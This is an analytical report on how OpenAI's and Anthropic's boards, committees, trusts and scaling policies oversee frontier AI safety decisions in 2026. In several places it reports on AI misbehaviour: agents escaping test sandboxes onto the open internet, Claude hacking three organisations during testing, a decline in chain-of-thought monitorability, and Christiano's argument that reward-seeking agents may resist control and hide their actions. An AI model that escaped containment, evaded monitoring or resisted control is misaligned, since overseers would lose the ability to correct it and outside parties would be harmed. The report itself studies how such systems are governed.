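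Since the halt, OpenAI has built a system called Control Room, which can stop a research model's further output within 35 seconds of an instruction. It works in the infrastructure that runs the models, so it doesn't require each research team to build its own off switch. Directors who ordered a training run to stop would still need someone with access to the system to obey them, but that person could no longer plausibly claim that stopping would take weeks.

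On 28 September, a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, news broke that the company would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not meet its safety requirements. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, told CNBC that for models OpenAI ships to users "we have an extremely high bar in terms of safety and alignment", according to Israel National News. This is the clearest public case in 2026 of OpenAI holding back a finished product for safety reasons. The decision did not stop the whole series, and four weeks later OpenAI published a safety document for a related model, GPT-6.1 Terra.

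The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra could easily have started with the SSC. Kolter had testified that the committee's questions before a final review sometimes caused delays, and such questions might have led management to withdraw the model before any vote. It is just as possible that Jain's team ran the tests, disliked the results and told the committee afterwards. OpenAI said in November that the SSC's role was to oversee such decisions, which is consistent with both explanations.

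### Paul Christiano joins the committee

Paul Christiano joined the SSC on 9 September, after the August pauses and the release of GPT-6 Astra. The OpenAI Foundation made him only an observer at the PBC, so he has no vote at the company that the SSC supervises, although Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining both of OpenAI's boards.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He said the numbers expressed his beliefs and did not come from a precise model. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and he wrote that his joining the board was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices.

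He argued that AI systems may soon do AI research without human help, and that progress could then speed up enormously because better systems would make still better researchers. He thought full automation could arrive in anything from several months to several years. He also argued that because developers train their agents to earn as much reward as they can, an agent that pursues reward hard enough might learn to resist control, gather resources and hide what it has done. He thought recent incidents had shown that this worry was not just theoretical.

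If Christiano is right, much of the danger would arise inside the company, during training and while staff use a model for research. A committee that mainly reviewed releases would address that danger late. Christiano wants developers to improve their safeguards, slow down where necessary and share evidence of risk. The SSC could press for all three.

*OpenAI Report Card* suggests that the appointment may have been closer to public relations than to proactive governance, because it came during an uproar over safety. The timing looks reactive, but a company that wanted only reassuring publicity could have chosen someone less critical. The man OpenAI appointed announced on his first day that the company was not on track.

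The September halt began within weeks of his arrival, and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra came 19 days after it. A known security failure is enough to explain the halt without his influence, and OpenAI had already paused training in August, before he joined. He wrote that he was encouraged by how seriously the other members of the SSC, the rest of the board and OpenAI's leadership took the risks. He has the knowledge to judge the committee, so this is modest evidence in its favour, but he wrote it on the day his appointment was announced, before he had much chance to see the committee at work.

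### The committee's staff

Christiano and Kolter can understand a technical report without help, but they serve part-time. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Kolter confirmed at the trial that the Foundation had made its first full-time hires only a few months earlier. The announced hires included Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who runs the Foundation's grants for making society more resilient to AI, and Jacob Trefethen, who leads its work on life sciences and curing diseases. By early September the Foundation still had no chief executive.

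At the same trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, was asked whether the nonprofit had staff working on AI safety research. He answered that the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety", and that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization". The Foundation doesn't need its own research laboratory, but the MOU makes one of its committees responsible for checking the PBC's safety decisions. Not For Private Gain took Taylor's answer as a sign that OpenAI's leaders had forgotten this responsibility.

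The OpenAI Foundation has enough money to give the SSC its own staff. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) relays a New York Times story about the size of the Foundation's assets in December. Most of that wealth is in OpenAI shares, but the Foundation had also planned to spend at least $1 billion within a year of March 2026. Twenty engineers and investigators who answered only to the SSC, at $1 million a year each, would cost $20 million, or 2% of that budget. With such a team, the committee could have had its own staff watch the cyber evaluations in June. The Foundation may have hired or borrowed people for this without announcing it, in which case OpenAI could say so at no obvious risk.

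### The dismissed researchers' letter

Until it has such a team, the committee depends heavily on what OpenAI's employees are willing to tell it. In the week before 9 October, the company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They responded with an open letter to the committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council.

All three had worked on matters the SSC oversees. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's safety case program and had coined the term "pacing", which 394 employees adopted in a petition about slowing frontier development. Balesni had worked on alignment tests and on getting rival companies to agree that their models should stay monitorable.

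In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni argued that the dismissals had frightened colleagues who used to raise concerns openly and consult outside experts. They wrote that conduct that was normal a month earlier now seemed to be grounds for dismissal, so nobody knew what was allowed. They denied leaking information to the press or dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside assessors, to stop making models harder to monitor, and to set clear rules for working with independent safety groups.

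OpenAI's research leaders replied publicly on 9 October, in a note that Financial Express reproduced. They wrote that an internal investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on sensitive information, and that it had also uncovered "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". They said OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They agreed that keeping models monitorable needed a commitment from the whole industry, and said that contracts with outside assessors were nearly ready. OpenAI announced those contracts in November.

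Without the investigators' findings, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's account or the researchers' is right. OpenAI did not describe the further breach, citing the privacy of employment matters. That is a normal reason, but it also suits OpenAI. Wang acknowledged opening a sensitive email in an executive's inbox. She said that OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and that she had reported her mistake within minutes. The researchers also mentioned rumors about the sharing of a memo at board level, which OpenAI had never raised with them.

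The SSC is better placed than outsiders to compare the two accounts, because the Foundation can demand access to the PBC's employees. It would have good reason to do so, because even if the dismissals were fully justified, employees who don't know exactly why their colleagues lost their jobs may become more careful about what they tell outsiders or directors. Balesni said he had been discussing his work with board members and senior executives, which suggests that directors had some contact with the people doing the safety research. Such contact would have been valuable before the Hugging Face attack. Research leaders replied for management, but the committee the researchers had written to has not answered publicly.

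The letter also raises the question of whether OpenAI knew before it released GPT-6 Astra that the model was harder to monitor. Korbak had been looking for the cause of a drop in "chain-of-thought monitorability" in Astra-class models, which is how well people or automated monitors can check the reasoning a model writes out as it works for signs of misbehavior. The Information, a technology news site, had reported in September that a new technique made Astra smarter and cheaper to run but harder to monitor. The letter does not confirm that explanation, because the researchers referred only to "supposed" new architectures. If OpenAI did know of the drop before the release, someone had to decide whether the gains were worth it. The PBC's directors are not allowed to count the savings as a benefit to shareholders in such a decision. OpenAI also has not disclosed whether the SSC considered the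 matter.

### Whether the committee is a working check

The MOU requires the PBC to report publicly at least once a year on progress towards its mission. The restructuring closed on 28 October 2025, and OpenAI had not published the first report by early September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety* page listed nine items from 7 October to 9 November, but none had a title indicating that it was the report, and none was a statement from the SSC. The list covers only one part of OpenAI's website, so the report may have appeared elsewhere, or it may be late.

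The safety committee's proceedings are confidential, so the lack of public evidence about its role doesn't show that it does nothing. The public learned of its two formal requests only because its chair testified in Musk's lawsuit. The committee could have demanded every pause in August and September, but no public evidence shows that it demanded any of them. The managers who announced the pauses had their own reasons to stop, including a cyberattack that had embarrassed the company and the risk of another.

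The evidence is firmer on the months before the attack. Whatever the directors knew, the tests continued for more than six weeks after staff noticed agents on the open internet, and Hugging Face was the first to tell the public. The committee was not an effective check on models in testing in the first half of 2026, though Kolter's testimony shows that it sometimes was one on models awaiting release.

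There is no public example of the SSC telling management to restore a safeguard or stop a release that management was determined to go ahead with. In every documented delay or pause, management either agreed with the committee or acted on its own. The committee may never need to overrule managers if they respect its requests, but it may also have avoided requests it expected them to refuse. Kolter's report that nobody pushed back is consistent with either explanation.

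Not For Private Gain calls for the annual report to state when the SSC used its powers, what it heard about the sandbox failures and when, what staff it has, and whether it had any say in OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. Some of the answers could expose security weaknesses or make employees less candid with the committee. Disclosing the dates of the formal requests and the names of the models would do neither, and Kolter has already told a court that there were two requests.

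## Anthropic: a trust that elects most directors and founders who hold most votes

OpenAI's nonprofit supervises the company through a board that consists mostly of the company's own directors. At Anthropic, a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company elects most of the directors, and seven founders hold a bare majority of the votes on most other questions that go to shareholders. The founders gained that majority when Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026. *Anthropic IPO & Cap Table* (Negi, 2026) reports that Anthropic priced the shares at $83 and that trading began on 19 November.

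### A shareholder with a different purpose

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 and set up the company as a public benefit corporation, whose directors answered only to its shareholders. In 2023 Anthropic announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which it described as "a different kind of stockholder". The LTBT holds Class T stock, which lets it elect and remove directors but gives it no general vote. The trustees own no part of the business, so they gain nothing when the share price rises.

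The LTBT is a "purpose trust", which exists to achieve an aim rather than to look after property for particular people, as most trusts do. Its aim is the same as Anthropic's. According to Morley and colleagues, the outside lawyers who helped design the trust, the trustees must use their powers to ensure that the company combines profit with its mission and with the interests of the people it affects.

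This duty requires balancing several interests and does not put safety first. Unlike OpenAI's directors, Anthropic's trustees and directors may weigh shareholders' returns in a safety decision, so they could more easily defend leaving an expensive safeguard off.

Anthropic wanted the trustees to weigh in on rare decisions with very large consequences and did not expect them to intervene in everyday business. It gave the example of ensuring that the company's leaders have reason to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks instead of trying above all to be first to market.

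Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. They were Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, Jason Matheny of the research institute RAND Corporation, Kanika Bahl of the development charity Evidence Action, Zach Robinson of the charity Effective Ventures, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Shah became chair. Christiano joined OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee in 2026.

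The trustees now elect their own successors to one-year terms, but they must first consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive. Shah still chaired the LTBT when the company filed for its listing. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* names two newer trustees, national security expert Richard Fontaine and former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke. In a statement Anthropic published, Bernanke said the effects of AI would depend partly on "the institutions we build around it".

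A separate agreement lets the trustees request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to their purpose. Anthropic can refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid work plainly out of proportion to the benefit. The OpenAI Foundation has a stronger right, because its board decides what is reasonable when the foundation and the company disagree.

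### From one seat to four

Anthropic's first investors agreed in 2021 to a Long-Term Benefit Committee, which was not due to elect a director until 2023. Anthropic used the time before then to redesign the committee as a trust, the LTBT. The trust started with one of five board seats. Its share would rise to two and then three as time passed or the company raised more money, giving it a majority within four years at the latest.

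*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critical essay, quotes a 2024 schedule that would give the trust a second board seat that July and a third in November. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes one of the charter's milestones, which depended on the board determining that the company had raised $6 billion. By November 2024 Anthropic had raised $13.7 billion.

However, the LTBT's appointees became a majority only in 2026, more than a year after the date on that schedule. That April the trustees appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The trustees may have taken their time to find good people. But in the meantime, management answered to a board that the LTBT apparently could have controlled but did not.

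The LTBT will keep its board majority after the listing, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus filed on 26 October. The board now has seven seats. The LTBT fills four, and holders of the Class F and Class A shares fill the other three. The filing assigned those three seats to Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president and board chair; and a director Anthropic had not yet named.

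The LTBT's four seats give it a majority of only one on the seven-member board, and its authority over those seats may have exceptions. The prospectus gives it that authority only "generally", and thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls one of the seats "trickier". If the trustees could not fill that seat freely, they would be sure of only three votes out of seven.

### The founders' share

Before the prospectus was published, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the founders would get extra votes for the first time, partly to protect them from pressure by outside shareholders. The prospectus confirmed this and set out five classes of shares.

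| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| F | The founders' company | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Business partners such as Google and Amazon | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
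| T | The LTBT | Elects and removes most directors | No |

Anthropic's Class N shares remove large partners' votes while those partners hold the shares. They are unrelated to the OpenAI Foundation's Class N shares, which give it control of OpenAI's board.

Anthropic has only one Class F share, which keeps its 50.1% however many Class A shares the company issues. The share belongs to Founder LLC, whose members are the two Amodeis, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* (2026) points out that Benjamin Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and whom people often call a co-founder, is not a member.

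Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use the share, so any four of them direct the full 50.1%. Dario Amodei and his sister need two of the other five to direct it, and four of the other founders could use it to vote him off the board.

If founders leave and nobody takes their places, fewer people are needed to direct the share, first three out of five and later two out of three. The founders' special votes start to expire only when no more than two founders or successors remain.

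The founders could also deadlock. When they cannot reach a majority, the Class F votes generally follow the proportions in which Class A holders vote, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). If six founders split three to three over a director, the Class A holders would in effect choose.

The founders have much more money at stake than the trustees. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists 241 million to 245 million Class A shares for each founder, including some options and other rights. Each founder's stake is worth about $20 billion at the offering price. The founders have pledged to give 80% of their shares to charity, which weakens their financial incentive but would still leave each with about $4 billion.

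### A dispute over a safeguard

Suppose Anthropic's management drops a safeguard from a new model because large customers find it annoying. The four directors elected by the LTBT want to restore it. The other three directors, including both Amodeis, support management, and so do most of the founders. The founders hold senior positions at Anthropic, so they would largely be supporting their own decision.

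Under Delaware's default rules, the four directors can pass a motion that the other three oppose. The four make up a quorum on their own, so the other three cannot stop a meeting by staying away. If all seven attend, the motion passes four to three, but it fails if one of the four abstains or misses the meeting. If one of the four permanently changes sides, the LTBT can remove that director, elect a replacement and ask for a new vote.

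The directors could then order Dario Amodei to restore the safeguard and dismiss him if he refused, unless Anthropic's charter or bylaws require more than a majority for this, as OpenAI's now do. The trustees could not dismiss him themselves because, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, their power works only through their choice of directors.

| Position | Who can remove the person |
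|---|---|
| Chief executive | The board |
| One of the LTBT's four directors | The LTBT |
| One of the other three directors | Holders of Class F and Class A shares, so in practice any four founders |
| Trustee | The trustees, by electing someone else when the one-year term ends |
| Member of Founder LLC | Nobody at will, but a member can lose the place by leaving Anthropic, selling too many shares or being removed for cause |

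If the board dismissed Dario Amodei as CEO, he would still be a director, because four founders could keep him in his seat. If the dismissal were without cause, he would apparently also keep his vote in Founder LLC. He could keep arguing against the safeguard at board meetings, but the engineers would no longer report to him.

The founders' 50.1% does not count in elections for the LTBT's seats, so they could not vote the four directors out. They could replace the third director on their own side, but this would not change the result.

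They might instead try to change the bylaws, as Delaware law lets shareholders do. If Anthropic's bylaws required five votes out of seven, the LTBT's directors could no longer give an order by themselves. The trustees would argue that such a bylaw changed the LTBT's rights and so had to go through the special procedure for changing them. Anthropic may well have blocked this in its new charter. But under the protective terms it described in 2023, the trustees would get notice of certain major actions, which alone would not stop a vote.

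On thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the founders can also overrule the LTBT together with employees, who hold Class E shares. An employee's Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity, so early employees with large holdings probably have the most influence. Anthropic's staff could therefore help reverse a board decision by voting, whereas OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign to reverse their board's decision in 2023.

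It is hard to predict which side employees would take. Many know the founders well and depend on them for promotion. But those who have given away part of their shares may worry less about what a safeguard costs, and some joined Anthropic because of its reputation for safety. The founders would have to persuade them that the directors elected by the LTBT were wrong about a particular risk, which would be harder than asking OpenAI's staff to save their own jobs.

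A shareholder vote at a listed company usually takes weeks to arrange, while four directors can meet within days. The directors could therefore restore the safeguard before the founders and employees overruled the LTBT. To remove the safeguard again, the founders would have to change the board or its powers and get a new decision, with the public watching.

The founders could also threaten to leave, as Altman and Brockman prepared to do when Microsoft offered them a new research group. But Anthropic's founders would be giving up control of the company as well as their jobs, because a founder who quits can lose membership of Founder LLC. If five of the seven left without successors, the Class F share's special votes would start to expire. The threat would still frighten the directors, since they could not easily replace people such as Brown, who is responsible for Anthropic's computing power,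 or Olah, who leads important research.

### Changing or ending the arrangement

Anthropic wanted to stop anyone from dismantling the LTBT during a crisis, but also to be able to correct mistakes in an untested design. Before the listing, the trustees and the shareholders could together change the LTBT's powers. The trustees and the board could also do so, but only until the LTBT gained the right to elect most directors, because the trustees would then in effect have been asking their own appointees for permission.

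Under what Anthropic called a "failsafe", a large enough supermajority of shareholders could also change the LTBT's powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority grew as the LTBT gained seats, because Anthropic expected that it would by then have more experience with the trust and that the stakes would be higher. Anthropic's announcement gave no percentages.

For years the main worry was that large investors would use the failsafe to get rid of a trust that cost them money. The listing makes this less likely, because Google and Amazon hold Class N shares without a general vote, and no supermajority of the whole general vote is possible without the founders' 50.1%. The founders cannot reach a supermajority alone either, so employees' votes matter. The threat now comes mostly from the people who run the company, and how serious it is depends on what share of the Class E votes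 the founders need. Popular founders could probably win half of them in most disputes, but winning nine tenths would be much harder.

Either special share could also disappear. The last column of the table below is partly inferred from the general rule that shareholders elect directors unless the charter reserves the seats.

| Shares in force | Who elects the directors |
|---|---|
| Class T and Class F | The LTBT elects four, and the founders in practice elect three |
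| Class T only | The LTBT elects a majority, and Class A holders elect the rest |
| Class F only | The founders in practice elect all of them |
| Neither | Class A holders elect all of them |

The worst case for a safety-minded director is that Class T is lost while Class F survives. The founders could then replace anyone on the board, and the chief executive would answer to directors whom he and his colleagues had chosen. Those directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose, but, like the directors of any public benefit corporation, they would have wide discretion in how they did so. KSL reports that Anthropic planned for a related danger, in which someone not bound by its mission acquires the Class T stock.

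When Class F ends, after a transition period, Class E ends too. Employees could then no longer vote to help overrule the LTBT, and thezvi concludes that the LTBT would run Anthropic from then on. The board would split into three groups of similar size, with one group elected each year to three-year terms.

Staggered terms like these slow a hostile takeover, because a new owner cannot replace the whole board at one annual meeting. That protection makes sense for Anthropic, which has often warned that AI might fall into authoritarian hands. But by default, directors on a staggered board can be removed only for cause. If that rule applied to the LTBT's directors too, the trustees might have to wait up to three years to replace one who had stopped caring about safety. To avoid this, the charter would have to preserve the LTBT's right to remove its directors at any time.

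### Who decides on a release

In its 2023 announcement, Anthropic said it expected its board to "make the decisions of consequence on the path to transformative AI", and that directors could weigh the public interest in decisions such as whether to deploy a particular system. But neither the announcement nor the lawyers' account of the LTBT describes a rule requiring management to get the board's approval before releasing a model. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, looked for such a rule in the prospectus and saw nothing explicit.

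The trustees can advise and replace the directors, but they cannot tell anyone to hold back a model. According to Popular AI, the prospectus gives them no authority over day-to-day management or the setting of strategy.

The board can still stop a release under its general power to direct the company's business. If management needed board approval before each release, the four directors could block a dangerous model by refusing it. Without that requirement, they must learn of the plan, call a meeting and win the vote before the release date. Anthropic runs its models on servers it or its partners control, so an order to withdraw a model after release would still protect future users.

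The board has a safety and risk committee, which might hear of such plans early. KSL names its members as Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former official in Donald Trump's White House. If the board has delegated its full power over safety to them, the two could order a filter restored without the other directors. If they can only advise, they would have to take the matter to the full board and find two more votes.

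Their counterparts at OpenAI have a clearer mandate, thanks to the published agreement with California's Attorney General. Anthropic was never a charity under an attorney general's supervision, and its board can probably change the committee's remit by an ordinary vote. If so, the four directors whom the LTBT elects could give the committee power over releases and a duty to report to the trustees, even if the Amodeis objected.

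Neither member is known for work on AI, whereas OpenAI's committee includes Zico Kolter and Christiano. Narasimhan does have long experience in an industry where companies must prove a product is safe before selling it. He and Liddell would need technical staff or outside experts to tell them whether a model's test results justified a release.

### Whether the trust is independent enough

The LTBT depends on Anthropic in several ways. Anthropic's directors picked the first trustees, who then began to pick their successors. They must consult the chief executive before they appoint a new trustee, and they get most of their information about the company from the company itself. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on the board committee for nominations and governance. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors for this work, but it exempts companies in which one shareholder controls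 the election of directors. Anthropic qualifies for the exemption because the LTBT elects most of its directors.

Morley and his colleagues present the closeness as deliberate. They wrote that the design balances the trustees' independence with "a close working relationship" with the company, and that one-year terms make the trustees re-evaluate one another often. Trustees who never spoke to management would probably choose worse directors. But short terms can discourage dissent, because a trustee who often disagrees with the others may not be re-elected. The consultation duty matters less than it may seem, because the chief executive can give an opinion on a candidate but cannot veto one.

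Other critics doubt that the trustees or the directors they appoint care enough about extreme risks. *What could be more topical on the EAF* summarises a post that calls Anthropic's trust and board weak, opaque and open to influence by investors. According to the post, the LTBT appointed at least one director with no visible focus on existential risks such as human extinction. Thezvi makes a similar point about the trustees, describing the LTBT as a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

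The choice of trustees supports thezvi's view. Bernanke knows a great deal about financial crises and Shah about global health, but the LTBT lost its best-known alignment researcher when Christiano left. Trustees can choose good directors without understanding a model's weights, but they need to recognise when management's account of a risk is wrong, and a trustee or director must then know enough to challenge it.

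Outsiders have also had trouble learning what the trustees can do. In *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, ailabwatch described obtaining the charter from the State of Delaware after Anthropic had discussed it only in general terms. ailabwatch found nothing alarming in it and counted this as a small point in Anthropic's favour, but its earlier concerns remained. The arrangement also included a trust agreement and a contract on the trustees' access to information, and Anthropic published summaries of both.

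Those summaries leave out details that would matter in a dispute. Shareholders can sue to enforce the trust's terms if they have owned a "sufficient percentage" of the company for a "sufficient period", but Morley and his colleagues gave neither number. If the founders' Class A shares were enough, the founders could sue the trustees for neglecting shareholders' interests while the trustees were fighting the directors over a safeguard. The summaries also omit who decides whether a request for information is unreasonable. Trustees who wanted to know why a safeguard had disappeared might first have to argue that their request was reasonable.

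Anthropic called the LTBT an experiment and wrote that it was "not yet ready to hold this out as an example to emulate". In its prospectus, it defended the founders' voting power by saying they were "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", and warned investors that the structure could lead to decisions that hurt the share price. Its examples of restraint included limiting access to Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at cyberattacks, and not developing image or video generators.

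These examples are some evidence that the founders will give up revenue for safety, although Anthropic also chose not to make images and videos because it wanted the computing power for other work. The examples show little about the LTBT, because management made the decisions and no director had to overrule it. So far, the trustees are known for appointing directors, not for removing them. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause development was a harder test for the board and the trustees, because this time management wanted to loosen a guardrail.

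## Anthropic's removal of its promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023, before any other AI company had such a document. The research group GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, counts 11 companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. The RSP grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, and a model with certain dangerous capabilities needed a higher level of protection. If that protection was not ready, Anthropic had to wait, and it acknowledged at the launch that this could mean temporarily halting the training of more powerful models.

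In October 2024 Anthropic gave itself more freedom in how it tested models but kept its central promise, which did not depend on what rivals did. The changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes that promise as a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the company's promise to pause. The RSP now lists the safeguards that Anthropic thinks every leading developer would need to adopt to keep catastrophic risks low, but Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

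### When Anthropic must still delay

Version 3 contains two duties to delay development or deployment, and both depend on Anthropic's rivals. The first three rows below summarise the policy, and the last row is an inference from what they omit.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clearly no rival is close | To delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
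| All rivals that have or will soon have such models can make that argument for theirs | To delay until its own risk reduction is at least as good |
| A rival has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at no greater cost | To try hard to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| A close rival has a highly capable model and weak safeguards | No duty to delay |

One careless rival is therefore enough to release Anthropic from both duties. Anthropic wrote that it had not yet had to choose between pausing and keeping up with such a rival, but that facing this choice was likely enough to prepare for.

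A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic would also consider the threshold met if AI had plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress and seemed likely to speed it up further. The old promise applied much earlier, for example to models that could help people make biological weapons. Anthropic still says it will maintain or improve its existing protections against that danger, but the new duties to delay do not cover it.

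In November 2026 the testing organisation METR estimated, after examining internal data and interviewing staff, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Much of the speedup came from AI help, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. METR's estimate is not directly comparable to the similar-sounding threshold in Anthropic's RSP. It covers only well-specified tasks, while the RSP refers to AI capabilities as a whole and uses a stricter baseline, the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much. Anthropic decides for itself whether it has crossed the threshold.

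### Risk Reports and Roadmaps

Anthropic added two kinds of public document when it dropped the promise. One is the Risk Report, due every three to six months, which covers what Anthropic's models can do, how well its safeguards work and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve the report and decide whether the company's plans can go ahead. They then send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT).

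If Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals would create much of the danger anyway, the board and the LTBT must both approve the report. This gives the trustees, who otherwise cannot hold back a model, something close to a veto when Anthropic is racing a careless rival.

The veto has weaknesses. Management drafts the report and so can influence how much the case seems to depend on rivals. Risk Reports also don't have to come out before each launch, so customers may already be using a model when the trustees first consider the report that covers it.

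The trustees can request an outside review of a report to help them judge what management tells them, and Anthropic needs their approval for its choice of reviewers. An outside review is required only when a report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important.

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy work. Anthropic says these are "not hard commitments" but promises to grade its progress in public. One goal, set in February 2026, was to find ways past its own filters against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders in its reward program. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that Anthropic met this goal in October, nearly three months early. Anthropic assessed the result itself, and missing the goal would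 not have required it to stop anything.

### Who approved the change

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the RSP, and the board approves them "in consultation with the LTBT". The trustees can advise against a change but cannot block it. Anthropic described essentially the same procedure in 2023. The company must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so outsiders may have no chance to object beforehand.

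Under that procedure, dropping the promise was the directors' decision, and one of them defended it publicly. Semafor reports that the director contrasted the new policy's flexibility with "tying [ourselves] to the mast", a reference to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him up so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. The old policy was less binding than this comparison suggests, because Anthropic's board had the power to change it.

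The changelog and the company's policy page give the date of the change but not how the directors voted or what the trustees advised. The directors elected by the LTBT were not yet a majority in February, so they could not have passed or blocked the change alone. They became a majority in April, and the board has since approved at least two more versions of the policy without restoring the promise.

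| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | First version, with the promise to pause |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | More flexible testing; promise kept |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | New thresholds; Anthropic no longer promises to define tests for the next safety level in advance |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | A security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Promise replaced by duties that depend on rivals |
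| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Makes clear that Anthropic may pause even when the policy does not require it |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | LTBT gains its powers over outside reviews |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Revised threshold for automated research; at least 200 employees, instead of all regular staff, get complete Risk Reports |

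Anthropic had loosened smaller rules before. In 2024, it finished a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline (Anthropic, 2026). The next version of the policy allowed six months, which Anthropic said would prevent rushed and less reliable testing. That may well be true, but the change also shows how easily a company can relax a rule it has just failed to meet.

### Whether a promise by one company does any good

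Anthropic argues that the danger to the public depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stops while others continue, it says, the least careful ones set the pace of development, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Semafor reports that an Anthropic executive told Time magazine it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

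This argument is stronger for misuse than for accidents involving the company's own systems, since someone whom Anthropic's model refuses to help may be able to use a rival's. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its AI model, Claude, had hacked three organisations during testing, which it discovered in a review of 141,000 test runs, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The old promise concerned training and deployment and might not have covered those tests. But if Anthropic had halted them until it could contain the model, the three organisations would have been safer whatever its rivals did.

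The argument is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own strategy. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that rivals copy responsible practices because recruits and customers ask for them. If so, a promise to pause could encourage rivals to act more responsibly, and dropping it could discourage them. But he also argues that a company has more influence when it is ahead, and a long pause would forfeit Anthropic's lead. He says that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a year's pause would probably leave Anthropic well behind, while a pause of a few weeks would not.

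In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reproduces a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, who charged that version 3 "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop" when the company cannot give enough assurance about risk. According to thezvi, Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. A more fundamental objection is that a promise was never binding if the company withdraws it once keeping it becomes difficult.

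The timing partly supports this objection. Anthropic gave up the promise before keeping it would have meant pausing while a less careful rival went ahead, so nobody will know whether it would have kept its word. But the old policy did affect what Anthropic did when following it required less sacrifice. The company calls it a "forcing function", meaning it pushed staff to get safeguards ready in time. Those safeguards included filters against biological weapons. Amodei says biologists joke about how restrictive the filters are and competitors sometimes use them as a selling point against Anthropic.

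GovAI concluded that, on balance, it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave a promise in place that it won't follow. That is a good reason to drop a promise management has already decided to break, but a weaker reason to make every duty to delay depend on what rivals do. Anthropic could, for example, have promised to pause for up to three months even if rivals didn't, which would have limited the disadvantage and still given directors a rule to enforce.

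Anthropic instead said in June 2026 that it would support a general pause only if several well-resourced developers in several countries agreed to stop on the same terms (Fortune, 2026). Under that condition, a single leading developer could prevent the pause, as could a government that wanted its own companies to continue.

### How directors could restore the promise

The four directors the LTBT elects could restore the promise without the other three, unless the charter or bylaws require more than a majority. The RSP calls for the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer to propose the change, but the directors could order them to do so. They could also change the procedure, because it is in a company policy, not a bylaw.

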